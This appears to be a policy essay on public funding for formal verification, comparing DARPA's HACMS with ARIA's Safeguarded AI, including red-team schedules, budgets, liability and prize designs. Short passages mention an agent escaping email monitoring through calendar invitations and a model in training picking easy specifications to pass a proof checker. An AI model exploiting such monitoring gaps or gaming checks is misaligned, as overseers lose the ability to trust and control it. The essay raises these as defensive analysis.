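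Large trained models have no equivalent of seL4, which already existed when DARPA began HACMS in 2012. A government that pays for proofs about these models is therefore in the position of NICTA's funders in 2004, and should expect many years of work and a high chance of failure.

HACMS also had checkable targets, such as whether a hacker could take over the drone. ARIA has found similar targets in the "AI inference stack", the software and hardware that run a trained model for its users. For example, engineers could try to prove that one customer's prompts never reach another customer, or that nobody can alter the model's weights without permission. "The model gives good medical advice" is not a property of this kind.

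Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to design a program and its proof together. AI provers have made that advice less compelling for ordinary software, since Claude proved theorems about libraries that people wrote without planning to verify them. AI provers don't have the same effect for trained networks, because the main obstacle there is the lack of a specification.

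Independent attack is the easiest part of HACMS to copy. ARIA planned to pay one red team £2 million to £3 million to attack everything its builders, called Blue Teams, produce, and no organisation may do both jobs. But ARIA's red team has much less time than the HACMS hackers, who had six weeks for each assessment. The Blue Teams build for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and everyone spends the eighth week reviewing the results. The red team can watch the builders at work and will use AI, but it was expected to handle three to five systems at a time. If the same people attacked five systems in turn, they would have one working day for each.

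A red team can also attack a trained model, and one dangerous answer shows that the model is unsafe. Finding no such answer is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the team can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. In HACMS, proofs about the most critical code covered inputs that the red team never tried.

DARPA paired an open quadcopter with a restricted helicopter, and a public AI program could do the same with models. University researchers could develop their methods on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and a company's engineers could then apply them to a private one. This should work well for the inference stack, because open and private models run on similar software. But DARPA was paying Boeing, and a rich AI company may see little reason to open its systems to a government's hackers for a small grant.

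ARIA handles secrecy differently. Blue Teams own the software they write but must publish all their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps to sell or deploy its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code.

Finally, DARPA had a customer within the US government. In the last phase of HACMS, researchers studied how their tools could help particular military programmes, including ship control systems and networked weapons, and wrote a report for each. ARIA has no ships or aircraft. Its contacts among security specialists and operators of critical infrastructure can help to get specifications right but have no obligation to use the results. Other parts of the British government could be the customer, as the NCSC is for seL4. But DARPA's long campaign to spread its own tools suggests that even a government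 customer may not be enough to get them adopted.

### How ARIA changed course

ARIA started Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million, a budget of the same order as HACMS's. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that keep it within verified limits.

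ARIA opened the programme with £3.5 million for mathematical theory and also set aside money for two rounds of applications (ARIA, 2024). Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £14.2 million for a software platform and for ways to help people work with it. ARIA later offered a single £18 million grant for machine learning.

| Part of the programme | Amount announced | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
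| Theory | £3.5 million in the first call | some projects finished, others active |
| Platform and interfaces | £14.2 million, later increased | under way |
| Machine learning | £18 million | cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications, first round | £5.4 million | projects continue to their planned end |
| Applications to physical systems, second round | £8.4 million | cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | £20 million | eight projects funded, call still open |

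The £18 million was to go to one non-profit organisation, which would train AI systems to use the programme's tools. ARIA had already paid several teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Dalrymple then told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the teams, as he recounts in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought it would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. ARIA stopped the competition and moved the money to its open-source tools.

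The applications changed too. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on safety guarantees in the first round. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The second round would have taken such work further. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled it because AI progress had disproved the programme's assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026, gives another reason in *Safeguarded AI*, writing that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

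ARIA therefore put £20 million into cybersecurity. Each Blue Team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, mostly for two to four people and their computing. ARIA expects a team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. Over seven cycles that would be up to £1.4 million, nearly half of a £3 million grant. By contrast, the cost of the original seL4 proof was almost entirely salaries. The eight funded projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA scheduled the first cycle to begin in September 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

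ARIA cites HACMS as its precedent. Ammann writes that the programme's verified components, such as seL4, "held up under sustained red-teaming on real systems", including a helicopter with people aboard. Ammann does not mention that the helicopter's version of seL4 had no finished proof. Still, HACMS is a better precedent for ARIA's present plan than for its first one, because the Blue Teams now work on the kind of target that DARPA chose. The two are also linked through Fisher, who now runs ARIA.

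### Other public money

The programmes that DARPA describes as successors to HACMS deal with old code, software certification and standard programming tools. Its AI programmes are separate. Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017, sought ways to continually check machines whose controllers learn from data. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning followed in 2022. It combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, which is easier to analyse. In 2025 DARPA began expMath, which aims to give mathematicians an AI co-author. AI that is better at mathematics would make proofs cheaper, but people would still have to decide what to prove about an AI system.

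Britain's AI Security Institute mainly tests advanced models. Its Alignment Project, which started in 2025 with £15 million, funds research into making AI systems behave as intended, and formal proof is at most a small part of that research. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget was to give the Institute another £120 million. The same Budget included £70 million for a national centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities. This £70 million is more than the entire Safeguarded AI budget, so Britain is spending more on finding flaws one at a time than on proving that whole classes of them are absent.

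Private donors give amounts similar to a single ARIA funding call. The AI for Math Fund awarded about $18 million in 2025 for tools and data that help AI do mathematics. Renaissance Philanthropy runs the fund with money from the trading firm XTX Markets.

### Arguments for public money

Companies have little reason to pay for the shared models of processors and languages that proofs depend on. ARIA points out that manufacturers often define a processor's behaviour only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, and that people discover ambiguities when two versions of the processor behave differently. A government can pay for a precise definition and require that everyone be allowed to use it. ARIA also wants teams to verify the software that checks proofs.

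Public money can also pay for verification by teams independent of the developer. Suppose an AI company proves that its monitoring software records every message an agent sends by email. The theorem may be true even though the agent can also send messages through calendar invitations. The company has no strong reason to publicize this gap, but an outside team hired to find gaps does. Ammann makes the related point that the value of a proof is limited by who is willing to act on it. A regulator, for instance, needs evidence that the proof applies to the version of the system in use. If the system is secret, cryptographic techniques might one day let the regulator check a proof without seeing the code.

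Some specifications also involve choices that a company has no right to make alone. An AI system that manages a power grid might save money by accepting a slightly higher risk of blackouts. The people who would lose their electricity should have a say in how much risk is acceptable, and ARIA funds research on how to give them one.

Long horizons are a weaker argument for public funding than they seem. Public money supported the first seL4 proof through five years of work, but ARIA's platform grants last 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. ARIA also abandoned two large parts of the programme within about two years of starting it. This flexibility was probably wise when AI was changing so fast, but a team attempting something as slow as the first seL4 proof could not count on ARIA's support to the end.

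ARIA estimates that a robust defence against purely technical cyberattacks would be worth at least £1 trillion a year to the world. A £20 million programme would then pay for itself by preventing one part in 50,000 of a year's damage. For British taxpayers counting only the benefit to Britain, the programme would have to prevent about one part in 1,500, if Britain suffers 3% of the damage. That still looks like a good bet, but the £1 trillion is the value of a complete solution, and ARIA's figures for the cost of cybercrime are rough projections from an older estimate.

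### Arguments against it

AI companies already pay for proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that Anthropic used its own Frontier Red Team for the project with Theorem. If a company would have paid for a proof anyway, a grant for it mostly saves the company money.

Write *V* for what a proof is worth to the public, *C* for the size of the grant and *p* for the chance that somebody else would have paid. The grant is a good use of public money if

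*(1 − p)V > C.*

With *V* = £10 million and *C* = £3 million, this holds as long as *p* is below 70%. It may well be higher for a proof about a famous library, but it is probably close to zero for a model of an unglamorous processor used in water pumps. ARIA in effect applied this test when it cancelled the machine learning grant because it had concluded that *p* was high.

If a proof costs £3 million today and will cost £300,000 next year, a government should usually wait, unless attackers are likely to exploit the code in the meantime. Specifications need more human judgement than proofs, so their cost should fall more slowly and a government gains less by waiting.

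Public money can also help AI companies in ways that taxpayers did not intend. Dalrymple expects these companies to use ARIA's free tools and examples to train their next models. He considers this a benefit, because bad work is much less likely to pass a proof checker than a set of tests, so a model in training can't easily earn a high score for it. But a checker doesn't assess whether the specification is any good, so a model allowed to choose its own specification could learn to choose an easy one. The public would also be subsidising more capable AI, which worries some of the same people who want AI to be provably safe.

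Another worry is that defence agencies will fund proofs for their own needs. They care most about keeping attackers out, and might neglect, say, a proof that software for assessing benefit claims follows the law. The history of seL4 suggests that military and civilian needs overlap a lot, since HACMS paid for virtual-machine support that civilian projects now use. A civilian funder doesn't remove the problem either, since ARIA, a civilian agency, dropped its plans for power grids and medicine supplies in favour of cybersecurity.

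The most serious objection is that software still needs maintenance after the programme that funded it ends. Safeguarded AI will finish at the end of 2027. In May 2026, Ammann still listed the maintenance and governance of its open-source tools among the questions ARIA had not answered. If keeping a £3 million proof up to date costs £300,000 a year, ten years of upkeep cost as much as the proof. ARIA could reserve part of its budget for this, but would then have less for the demonstrations it needs to attract other funders.

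### Liability, procurement and prizes

Governments can also get proofs without choosing which researchers to pay, for example by making companies liable for the damage their software causes. Fisher and colleagues think full proofs will probably never be affordable in some sectors, such as online entertainment, unless regulation, liability or insurance requires them. Car makers already bear some of the cost of flaws in their software. In 2015, after two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a motorway, its maker had to recall 1.4 million vehicles.

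The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for AI companies, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth £10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing £100 billion of damage. The expected damage is £1 billion, but the company expects to lose only 1% of £10 billion, or £100 million, and will spend no more than that on prevention. Weil proposes larger penalties for smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. Even perfect liability rules would not stop companies from free riding on shared models of processors.

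Governments could use procurement rules to require proofs from their suppliers. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military agencies would start to demand proofs of correctness in their contracts. A health service buying AI could similarly require proof that its supplier's other customers cannot read its patients' records. Such rules suit properties that somebody has already proved for a comparable system. If a government demands a proof that nobody knows how to produce, it will get no bids, or bids with specifications too weak to be useful.

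Some people, including Tegmark and Omohundro, want to go further and make proof a condition of running any powerful AI. ARIA's original hope for gatekeepers was close to this. Such a rule would cover companies that never sell to governments. It would also amount to a ban on today's large models, since nobody can yet formally state what it would mean for one of them to be safe in general, let alone prove it.

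Prizes let a government pay only for success. DARPA used them in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The winners received $4 million in August 2025. Machine-checked proofs suit prizes unusually well because the judges can test an entry by running the proof checker. A government could, for example, offer £5 million for a proof that the multicore version of seL4 matches an agreed specification. It would not need to guess whether a university, a start-up or an AI company was most likely to succeed.

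A prize cannot replace grants for writing the specification, however, because that has to be done before the contest starts. Prizes also favour entrants who can afford to lose, and in this field those are increasingly AI companies with their own computers. A winner has no reason to maintain the proof after collecting the money, so the sponsor could pay in yearly instalments, each due only if the proof still holds for the latest release.
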